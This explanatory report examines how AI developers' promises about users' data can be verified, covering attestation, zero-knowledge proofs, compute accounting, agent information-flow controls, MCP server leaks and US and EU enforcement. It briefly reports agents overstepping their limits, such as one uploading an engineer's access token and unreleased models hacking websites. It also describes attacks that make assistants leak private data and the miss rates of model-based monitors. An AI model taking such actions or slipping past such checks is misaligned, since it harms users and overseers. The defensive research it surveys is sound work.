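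Despite these weaknesses, attestation is the most practical evidence so far for a promise not to keep requests. A service that keeps nothing has no chats to train on or erase, so it satisfies T and D for every request it handles. Ordinary chatbots store users' history, so they can't make the same promise. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early review of Apple's design, pointed out that the promise to keep nothing could hold only while Apple used the system only to answer requests, because any models trained there would retain some of the data.

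A developer could instead run training inside protected hardware and have the processor attest to that. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention AICert, a tool that ties the hashes of a dataset, the training settings and the finished weights to a measurement of the machine. AICert supports only fine-tuning, and only with one predefined set of software.

### Re-running samples of a training run

An outsider who doesn't trust the hardware can repeat part of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed this idea in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, called checkpoints, and logs the batches of data and random choices used between them. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues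 also used the fact that a model briefly predicts recent training data unusually well. This effect will be missing for any data that the log lists but the model never saw.

Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 intervals, trains on opted-out chats in ten of them, and replaces those batches in the log. A verifier who repeats 100 randomly chosen intervals, using a tenth of the original run's compute, has about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If the developer used opted-out chats in only one interval, the chance falls to 10%. Sampling is therefore better for checking rules about how most of a run was done than for checking T, which a developer can break with a single batch.

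When the verifier repeats a falsified interval, the mismatch should usually be obvious, as Suliman and colleagues found with existing forgeries. But the verifier needs the weights and training data to do this, so the developer still has to open its systems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, and call this "a tall order".

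### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement could be "this training step, applied to the data and weights with these fingerprints, produced weights with this new fingerprint". The verifier sees only the fingerprints and the proof.

To produce the proof, the developer's software rewrites each calculation in the training step as equations over whole numbers. The verifier then sends random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The main technique for checking long sums, called sumcheck, takes n short rounds for a sum of 2ⁿ terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The developer still has to process every term, so making a proof takes much more computation than checking it.

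In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) compare the reported overhead of different systems. The largest language models with proofs of individual training steps have 13 billion parameters. VeriLoRA, the system that produced these proofs, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps that would normally take about 40 minutes to run would take 29 days on the same kind of chip. The proofs cover only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights.

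The overhead is so large partly because AI chips are designed for fast, approximate arithmetic, while the proofs need exact arithmetic on much larger numbers. The software also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the software handles one layer at a time to fit the work on a single chip.

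*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties its proofs to a record of the data's origin and a policy on its use, and reports faster proving times of 17 to 31 seconds a step. At that speed, a developer could prove 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in two to four days, which seems practical for an occasional small run. A laptop checked the proof for a complete run in about 0.2 seconds.

Proving the much longer training of a chatbot from scratch is still infeasible. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network far smaller than a modern chatbot. The paper instead proposes a proof about the finished model. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. An auditor then chooses texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with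 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds on a text of 512 tokens.

This could strengthen the canary tests that outsiders run, though it doesn't show which data the model was trained on. The developer could supply the model's loss on the planted string and its alternatives, and prove the numbers correct without revealing the weights. Because the fingerprint comes first, the developer couldn't alter the model after learning which strings were in the test. Ranking 1,000 strings one at a time would take about 36 hours on one chip.

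An auditor could also ask about the training set directly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer publishes fingerprints of the dataset and the weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later choose a function for the developer to run on the hidden data, and the developer proves that the answer is correct. To check T, the function could count the matches between the training set and a list of opted-out chats.

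Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in the developer or a chip maker, but they do depend on the software that checks them. Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's proof code to forge a proof of a quantum computing result that nobody had achieved, and the program accepted it even though the mathematics was sound.

### What a proof about one run leaves out

Suppose that a developer overcomes all these costs and proves that a training run used no opted-out chats. T could still be broken, because the proof covers one run and T covers all of them. The developer can extend the proof to more runs, but each extension leaves another gap:

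| The developer proves that opted-out chats were absent from | T could still be broken if |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's final training run | That run started from a model trained on opted-out chats |
| Every run that changed the chatbot's weights | A scorer trained on opted-out chats guided one of those runs |
| Every run behind the chatbot, including those for scorers and for models that wrote its training text | The developer trained a separate safety classifier on opted-out chats |
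| Every run that the developer has declared | The developer carried out a run that it didn't declare |

More proofs of the same kind can close the first three gaps but not the last, because outsiders can't ask for a proof about a run they don't know exists. This is the completeness problem. The earlier proofs remain valid even if there was a secret run.

All four rows also depend on the developer having a correct list of opted-out chats. The comparison could miss an unlabelled copy of such a chat, for example in a table of ratings.

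A developer could avoid the completeness problem by making a narrower promise, such as "We did not train the chatbot you are using on opted-out chats," which covers one model and a limited number of earlier runs. The developer would also have to show that the model answering users is the one in the proof. Attestation can show this, as can zero-knowledge proofs of individual answers, which take much less computation than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues list a system that generates and proves 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. Many users would probably be satisfied with this promise, though it would allow the developer to train internal models on their chats.

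D is harder to prove than T because copying a file leaves no mark on the original. A developer can prove that it ran a deletion program, or that it destroyed the key to an encrypted file, but neither proof rules out an earlier copy. Ten million chats of 1,000 words each take up about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

Attestation could help if it covered a chat from the moment it arrived. The user's phone would encrypt the chat so that only attested software could read it. That software would be unable to export the text and would destroy the key within 30 days of a deletion request. Outsiders could then assess the claim that no copy exists by examining the software. But every program that needed the chat, including the safety classifiers, the backup system and any training job, would have to run inside the same protected environment. Chats collected before the developer built the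 system would remain outside it. A model trained inside it would also carry some of the chats' influence out when the developer released it.

### Accounting for all of a developer's computing

Some researchers propose addressing the completeness problem for training by checking all of a developer's computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". The operator of a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and lets a verifier check the entries. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

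They had in mind international treaties that limit very large training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise considers work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The method fits that purpose because nobody can train a very large model on a few spare chips. Fine-tuning a model on users' chats, however, takes much less computing.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the developer accounts for 99% of these, 720,000 are left unexplained. A fine-tuning run on 64 chips for one day uses 1,536 chip-hours, so more than 400 such runs could fit in the unexplained 1%. To rule out even one, the developer would have to account for all but about 0.002% of its chip-hours. Faults, idle time and measurement error would probably exceed that.

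Checking the register is difficult even for large runs. The verifier could repeat some of the work, which again needs a data centre that both sides trust. It could also measure each chip's power use, but Scher and Thiergart think that a verifier probably can't tell what a chip is doing from power readings alone if the chip's operator is trying to mislead it. The verifier also has to know about every chip, including any that the developer rents from other companies or keeps at an undeclared site.

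Better hardware might make the register more reliable. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which would monitor everything going in and out and sign statements about it. Opening the case would erase the signing key. The proposal still has unsolved technical problems, and O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list physical tampering, cost and the protection of trade secrets among the open questions about such hardware.

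Baker and colleagues also consider methods that rely on staff, such as interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. Companies could introduce these now, and they may suit data-use commitments better than chip accounting. A fine-tuning run too small to notice in the chip register still needs someone to choose the chats and start the job. Someone also has to make a hidden copy of deleted chats, which uses almost no computing and would never appear in the register. How much these channels reveal depends on how many people know about the violation and whether they are willing to report it.

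### Proving the enforcement code correct

Attestation identifies the software on a server, but it doesn't show that the software is correct (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). Testing can find bugs, but only for the inputs someone tries. In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what a program should do and prove mathematically that it does so for every input the proof covers. A second program checks each step of the proof.

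Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its Claude model had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude had to fix bugs in some libraries before it could complete the proofs. The proofs for one library for RISC-V chips rule out memory errors that would crash its single-threaded test programs, for any input up to a set size.

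A developer could use the same approach on the program that decides whether a training job may read a dataset. For T, the specification might be that the program always denies training jobs access to opted-out chats. This program is small and its rule is precise, so the proof should be manageable. With attestation, an outsider could also confirm that the server is running the proven version. Anthropic's results don't directly provide such a proof, because a library can be free of memory errors and still send chats to the wrong place. Someone would also have to write a specification about data use and prove that the program meets it.

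The proof would also depend on its assumptions. A verified program relies on the labels it receives, so it can't detect a missing or wrong one. The fault that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's configuration files could also have defeated a verified program, because an insider could have used the fault to load other software alongside the program.

Learned components, such as the language model that Meta uses to help label data, are much harder to verify. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "this field contains private information", so there is nothing exact to prove about the model's answers. Researchers can prove simpler properties of networks much smaller than a language model, which has billions of parameters. *Certified but Private* (2026) reports that such a proof takes about 23 seconds for a network with two layers of 20 units that recognises handwritten digits. The proof does not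 reveal the network's weights.

Developers can put verified code around a learned component instead. For example, a program could refuse to release any dataset for training unless a classifier had marked it as permitted, and a proof could guarantee that the program follows this rule whatever the classifier outputs. But if the classifier wrongly marked a private chat as permitted, the program would still release it.

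## Can data-use rules bind an AI agent while it works?

Engineers can also put code around an AI agent, in which a model chooses where data goes. The agent receives a task in plain language and decides, step by step, which files to read and which services to call. Meta's Policy Zones can list a query's input and output tables before the query runs, but nobody can make such a list for an agent because no fixed program describes its data flows in advance.

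*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that many agents follow. A program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model replies with a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as searching a mailbox. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. Each result can change what the agent does next. For example, if a user asks an agent to finish today's tasks in a to-do app, the agent has to read the list before it can tell whether it needs the email tool or the calendar.

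Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A company that wants agents to use its calendar, for example, can run a program called an MCP server, which lists the available operations and carries them out for agents. By June 2026, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues had found 78,302 candidate server projects (*MCP-Eco*, 2026), though some may not be servers.

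### A rule in the prompt or a check outside the model

The simplest way to impose a rule is to write it in the agent's prompt, for example "Do not send customers' data to outside services." This makes a violation less likely, but the model has to recognise that the rule applies and interpret it correctly. If it doesn't, nothing blocks the tool call. Mistakes can happen without an attacker. Anthropic records an incident in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attributes it to an overeager model.

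The alternative is to put a separate program, such as a policy engine, between the model and its tools. The program checks each call the model proposes against the rules, then makes the call or refuses it. It applies the same rules whatever the model has read or concluded.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using simulated personal assistants that held private information and received requests from other people. Assistants given one prompt, with a detailed procedure for checking identity and obtaining consent, leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the private items under attacks from earlier research, but 43.8% to 75.6% under three new attacks. The researchers' own system, FlowSeal, checks every attempt to write or share data, and leaked at most 3.3% in any test. The comparison favours FlowSeal because the researchers designed the new attacks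 to exploit weaknesses in prompts, but it still shows that a prompt's low leak rate in one test is a poor guide to its leak rate in another.

### One call under commitment P

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a check that suits commitment P, the promise to use business customers' data only to provide the service. Suppose that an employee of a business customer asks an agent to summarise a contract. Before the agent starts, a trusted program turns the request into a grant, a record of what the agent may do for this task. With context labels like those of Costa and colleagues added, the check would work as follows:

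1. The agent asks to read the contract, which the customer's file store has labelled BUSINESS_DATA. The grant covers this, so the check allows it.
2. The text enters the model's context, the material it works from. The check now treats everything the agent writes as BUSINESS_DATA.
3. The agent drafts a summary and proposes sending it to an outside analytics service, perhaps because a tool's description recommends recording every finished document.
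4. The check compares this call with the grant.

| | Allowed by the grant | Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Summarise the contract | Pass |
| Operation | Read, rewrite, send | Send | Pass |
| Data label | BUSINESS_DATA | BUSINESS_DATA | Pass |
| Destination | The employee | Analytics service | Fail |

A single failure blocks the call. The agent can still send the summary to the employee, because that call passes on every row. DelegateGuard also logs the reason for each refusal, so an auditor checking P could see what the agent had tried to do. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the second agent's grant cannot be broader than the first's, and cancelling the task cancels both grants.

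The check gives the right verdict only if the grant is correct. If the employee had asked the agent to put the summary in the company's own analytics account, sending it there would be part of the service, and the grant should list that destination. In a test by Tran-Truong and colleagues, the check blocked all 45 attacks when the grants were correct. When the researchers made the grants too broad by adding one unnecessary outside destination, 30 of the attacks succeeded.

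A check on an agent's tool call also has to account for the data that the call itself will read. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check based only on what the agent has already read would find nothing restricted and allow the call. APPA therefore works out the label that the call would produce, under which the email may go only to people allowed to see both the agent's current context and the ledger.

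Checks on tool calls also miss whatever an agent does without a declared tool, and coding agents routinely write and run their own programs. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) run the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and check file changes and network requests as they leave it. These checks cover the agent's own programs as well as its tools.

### What tool servers do with the data

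Once a check has allowed a call, the tool server's code controls what happens to the data. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers from GitHub and public directories and found privacy leakage risks in 1,317 of them (12.4%).

They used CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, to turn each server's code into a searchable database of its variables, function calls and data movements. They then searched it for sensitive values, such as passwords written into the code, the contents of credential files, and variables with names like "email" or "token". A filter removed lookalikes such as `tokens_used`, which only holds a count. The program then traced whether each value could reach a log, an outgoing web request or a result returned to the model.

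The researchers checked 200 of the flagged servers by hand and found that eight (4%) had been flagged by mistake. They report seeing no missed leaks but don't describe checking any servers the program had passed, so the share of leaks it misses is unknown.

Most of the risks involved careless logging. The program found 1,110 servers that printed or logged credentials and 628 that printed or logged personal details such as email addresses. Some servers did both. At most 53 passed sensitive data to an outside service or back to the model, and some of these may be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a server puts its access key in the header of a web request, which is how programs normally identify themselves to a paid service.

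Logging can still break a commitment. If a tool server logs part of a chat and the user later deletes the chat, the developer's deletion program may not delete the logged copy. If the developer runs the server, that could break commitment D, the promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days.

### Asking for consent in narrower steps

An app can also ask the user before each call. MCP's specification requires consent before an agent uses a tool, but lets the app decide how to ask. Repeated prompts don't work well. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of them and paid less attention as prompts increased. Many apps therefore offer an "Always Allow" button, which may cover every file and recipient the tool can reach.

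Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, propose a system called ConLeash, in which each approval covers a limited range of calls. It describes a call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. As in Legalease, the values form a lattice, here with a single file below its folder and the folder below the whole computer. A new call φ needs no further approval if it falls within an approved one, φ′, on all four attributes:

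φ ⊑ φ′ ⟺ (source ⊑ source′) ∧ (destination ⊑ destination′) ∧ (sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′) ∧ (effects ⊑ effects′).

For example, a user might let an agent search for prices anywhere in `/project/sales/`. Later searches in that folder go ahead without a prompt. If the agent tries to search `/home/`, ConLeash asks again because the source is broader than the user approved. Users can also set fixed rules that no later approval can override, such as never sending files outside `/project/` to external recipients. A company could use such a rule to stop employees from waiving a restriction on its data when prompted.

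ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of the steps in 984 test sessions that a language model generated and the researchers reviewed. In a replay of 50 real sessions from six software developers, ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls (95.5%) that went beyond what the user had approved, while "Always Allow" caught none. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks calls, caught 2.1%, but it looks for calls that are dangerous in themselves. The researchers labelled the replayed calls using the same lattice that ConLeash uses, which probably helped its score.

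In a study with 16 participants, 15 preferred ConLeash to ordinary prompts. Participants chose "Always Allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, but ConLeash's "Always Allow" always had limits. ConLeash correctly converted 45 of the 48 fixed rules that participants wrote in plain English. The three failures involved vague rules such as "don't touch my photos".

A language model first had to classify a call, which took 4.69 seconds. Checking the call against the lattice then took 8.2 milliseconds. A misclassified call could wrongly pass or fail the check.

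### How much work agents can still do

A check that refused every action would keep P perfectly but stop the agent from doing any work. Hempel and colleagues measured this trade-off on a standard set of agent tasks. Without protection, the agent completed 82.7% of ordinary tasks. When KAIROS refused everything its rules didn't clearly permit, the agent completed only 42.7%. In its normal mode, KAIROS holds unclear actions while the agent keeps working, and a second model decides on them before they take effect. In this mode, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks, and about the same share of attacks succeeded as under the strict rules. The checks added about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and slightly less to each network request, not counting the time the second model took.

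FlowSeal also completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as the best of the prompt-based defences (72.4% compared with 75.9%). DelegateGuard's check takes one or two microseconds. But *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, warns that some other methods add substantial delays because they run a task several times or track many separate variables. It also calls for better rules on when a system may relax a label.

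Another way to keep agents useful is to limit what the model reads. In FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, a program can store a restricted document under a short name and show the model only that name. The agent can then forward the document to a permitted recipient without reading it. If the agent needs a fact from the document, a separate model with no tools reads it and replies in a fixed format, such as yes or no. With OpenAI's o1, an older model, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than a basic agent under enforced rules. APPA instead has a temporary copy of the agent read the document and return one of a fixed set of answers. Its agents completed 64.2% to 91% of their tasks.

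OpenAI has released a blunter control for ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). When it is on, browsing uses only stored copies of web pages, and no live requests leave OpenAI's network (Help Net Security, *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*, 2026). The version for personal accounts also stops ChatGPT from changing data in connected apps and disables the finance and shopping features (Help Net Security, *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*). Willison (2026) welcomed the fact that no AI model decides what to block, but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against determined attempts to steal data.

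### Once restricted text is in the context

Label creep can affect an agent within minutes, because a cautious check labels everything the agent writes after reading a restricted document. If an agent makes ten calls and reads a contract in one of them, at a random point, an average of 5.5 calls will carry the contract's label, even if most have nothing to do with the contract.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks to test whether arranging agents differently could prevent it. Dividing the work among more agents helped, as did giving all the restricted reads to a few of them. But more agents meant more connections to monitor, and no arrangement removed the problem. The simulation used no language models, so the exact figures may not carry over to real agents. Gregory and colleagues conclude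 that these systems need a safe way to remove labels, which means someone or something has to approve each reclassification.

That decision is hard because a summary can reveal a document's content without copying any of it. "The supplier can leave in March" may reveal a contract's most sensitive clause, but a search for matching text would find nothing. FlowSeal uses a second model to compare the proposed output with the protected records. *GIF* (2026) first estimates which labelled passages influenced the output most, then gives those passages to a model that allows or denies the action.

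An agent that is allowed to share some information may still share too much. *MNC* (2026) gives the example of an agent that knows why someone is unavailable for a meeting, but the program arranging the meeting needs only a free time. MNC chooses a message that is sufficient for the task and has a low estimated risk of revealing anything else.

Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that some judgement about content is unavoidable. If an agent may post where outsiders can see, a check that ignores content will treat a harmless post and one containing a secret the same way. In their longer tests, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked tasks to nine. All nine involved comments on a public code repository, where the agent had permission to post.

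A second model can judge content, but it also makes mistakes. FlowSeal's guarantee holds only if its second model never wrongly approves a message. Anthropic's tests of auto mode, as summarised by gu-log (2026), give some idea of the error rates. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its task, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The first stage alone missed only 1.8% of those artificial attempts, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of the real calls. P does not allow for occasional errors, so a developer would do better to enforce permitted destinations with fixed rules and use a second model only to judge content.

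None of these checks covers the connection between the agent and its model either. KAIROS treats this connection as internal and assumes that the model's provider isn't working with an attacker. That assumption is reasonable for stopping outsiders, but P is a promise by the provider. When an agent reads a contract, the text goes to the provider's servers, where the customer's check can't control what happens to it. A customer can avoid this by running an open model on its own machines. Otherwise, keeping the contract out of a later training set depends on the provider's data pipelines.

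## Who can demand the evidence, and what follows from a broken commitment?

A customer can ask to see a provider's data pipelines, but the provider can refuse unless a contract, a law or a court requires it to show them. In the United States, consumer protection law is the main way to compel disclosure. The European Union goes further and requires companies to keep evidence of how they handle personal data.

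### False statements about data use

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who interpret it reasonably and concerns something that affects their choices. The agency doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. In January 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that its authority covers broken privacy promises, including secretly training on customers' data.

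This test handles vague wording differently from a policy checker. In Legalease, commitment T (no training on opted-out users' chats) permits training on rated chats if the rule's writer included that exception. The FTC would ask what an ordinary user takes the promise to mean, and an exception on a separate help page might matter little if few users see it. A developer could therefore enforce its own version of T perfectly and still have made a deceptive statement.

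The FTC gathers evidence with civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. They can require a company to produce documents, answer written questions and send people to testify, and the agency can ask a federal court to enforce them. The FTC could use one to obtain a lineage map, a list of the datasets behind a model, or the record of who removed a label. But the agency has to know what to ask for, and the company's staff usually do the searching. If nobody has labelled a table of users' ratings, they may miss it, as the automatic checks did.

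In October 2026 the FTC sent such demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency confirmed that it was looking into potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, citing a person familiar with them. The FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials and documents detailing the companies' privacy policies. Investigators could use these documents to compare what a company told the public with what its staff wrote internally. The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites, so the request for privacy documents is not evidence that either company broke a data-use commitment.

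State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws. Curi reports that a group of them sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company had misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

### Deleting the model

The FTC's 2021 case against Everalbum, a photo storage company, involved promises much like T and D (erasing deleted chats within 30 days). Everalbum had told users of its Ever app that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, the feature was on by default for most users, who for a time could not turn it off. The company also used millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. It had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

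Everalbum settled without paying a fine. The FTC's order required it to delete the photos of deactivated users, the face data it had derived without consent, and any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part with users' photos. Deleting whole models avoids the problem of removing one person's influence from a trained model. The requirement's wording is also broad enough to cover indirect uses of the data. A chatbot developer under the same order would have to delete any scorer trained on the data, and arguably any chatbot trained with that scorer.

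Compliance with an order like this is still hard to verify. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, so the check still relied on the word of a company that had already made a false statement about deletion, though lying this time carried much heavier penalties. The remedy would also cost a large AI developer far more than a photo app, and a court or agency might hesitate to order the destruction of a model that millions of people use.

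In a more recent case, companies claimed to use more data than they did. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold small businesses a service called Active Listening, which supposedly detected conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers and used them to target advertisements. The service could not do this, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*. The firms were reselling email lists bought from data brokers. They also falsely claimed that consumers had opted in (MLex, *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms*, 2026).

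The FTC (2026) announced in May that the three firms would pay a total of $930,000, and it made the orders final on 26 August, after which the firms could face civil penalties for violating them. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so a final order makes any later one much more expensive.

Recordings of the traffic from people's phones would have shown that these firms weren't eavesdropping, yet their statements were still deceptive. The FTC also said the firms would have broken the law even if the service had worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026). Because the case involved business customers, it is also relevant to commitment P, the promise to use business customers' data only to provide the service. For a large AI developer, an order to delete a model would be a more serious penalty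 than the payment, which would be trivial.

### Europe's duty to demonstrate compliance

In an FTC case, the agency has to show that a statement was false. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, instead puts the burden of proof on the company. A company that decides how personal data is used must comply with the regulation's principles, including purpose limitation, and be able to demonstrate that it complies. An AI developer that cannot say which chats went into a training set therefore has a legal problem, even if none of them came from users who had opted out.

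National data protection authorities enforce the regulation. They can audit a company, order it to provide information, and obtain access to its premises, its equipment and the personal data itself. An authority could therefore run its own search for deleted chats, which no outside researcher can do. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the national authorities, said these authorities could also order a company to erase a model it had developed with unlawfully processed data.

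Users have a narrower right to ask for a copy of their personal data and an explanation of what the company uses it for. This right covers chats stored under their account, but it may not cover copies in a training set from which the developer has removed the account details.

Business customers can demand more. If an AI developer processes personal data on a customer's behalf, the GDPR requires their contract to let the customer, or an auditor it appoints, inspect that processing. This is probably the most direct legal route to checking P. In practice, suppliers often offer a standard report from an outside auditor instead, and most customers would struggle to inspect a data pipeline. The right also covers only personal data, so it doesn't help a company worried about its source code unless the contract extends it to code.

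The regulation doesn't specify what counts as a demonstration. It requires records that describe the purposes of processing and the categories of data, and a developer can meet much of this requirement with written documents. The records don't have to be in a form that software can check against a running system.

### Published summaries of training data

Two newer laws require developers to publish information about training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models released before that date, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking the rule on 2 August 2026.

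In the Commission's template for the summary, developers answer yes or no to whether they trained the model on data from users' interactions with it, and whether they used data from their other services. They also describe the services involved in general terms. A "yes" is almost useless for T, because a developer that trains only on the chats of consenting users and one that ignores every opt-out will both give that answer. A "no" would be a clear statement that someone could later prove false.

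California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes personal information. As with the EU template, the summary describes whole datasets and not the choices of the people whose data they contain. Neither law requires developers to publish lineage records or a hash of the training set, so readers cannot check the summaries.

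### When a court overrides a deletion promise

A court may also order a developer to break its deletion schedule. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including those it would normally have deleted. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, who thought the logs might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. A district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved.

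D contains no exception for court orders, though developers' published policies usually do. An auditor who searched OpenAI's systems that summer for chats deleted more than 30 days earlier would have found many, but they would not necessarily have been violations. To identify any violations, the auditor would have needed a label such as `LEGAL_HOLD` on each preserved chat, with the date and scope of the order. The label would also let the auditor check that only people working on the case had read the chats, and that OpenAI erased them once its duty to keep them ended.

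The order didn't affect business customers with agreements under which OpenAI stored none of their data. A promise to keep nothing is safer than a promise to delete later, because it leaves little data that a court could order the company to preserve.

Litigation also gave outsiders access to the data. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' side 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Few academic researchers have had access to comparable data. However, the users whose conversations were included had no part in the dispute, and the publishers were looking for copied articles rather than broken data-use commitments.

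### Current disputes over wording

A ChatGPT user alleges in a San Diego federal court case that OpenAI wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. OpenAI asked the judge in July 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that she had consented by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). This defense shifts the argument from what the software sent to what the policy told her, which makes PoliCheck's distinction between clear and vague disclosure relevant. A sentence about sharing data with vendors might broadly cover the alleged flows, but the court may have to decide whether, by accepting it, she agreed to let Meta and Google receive the content of her prompts.

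Two users filed a second suit in September 2026, which they hope to turn into a class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, as Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports. OpenAI's privacy policy does list vendors among the recipients of users' data, but a reader might think of a company that hosts servers rather than a person reading the chats.

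No court has ruled on the facts in either case, so neither is evidence that OpenAI did what the users allege. If the suits continue, the users' lawyers can request internal records and question employees under oath. A settlement or an early dismissal would end that process, and the public might never learn what the records contained.

### Assessors inside the companies

Regulators and courts usually act after something has gone wrong, but in autumn 2026 two developers began letting outside researchers work inside the company before then. By mid-October, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had "employee-like access" at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

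Neither company lists commitments about users' data among the subjects to assess. Anthropic describes an assessment of its models and safety practices, and OpenAI lists model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The assessors' plans focus on model behaviour instead of data use. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Supporters of these arrangements haven't made data use a priority either. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment.

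The assessors will nevertheless work close to the evidence that T requires. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors may receive source code, training data and time with its engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. An assessor with that access could search a training set for canaries planted from opted-out accounts. OpenAI would have to widen the agreed scope for this, but it wouldn't have to build much.

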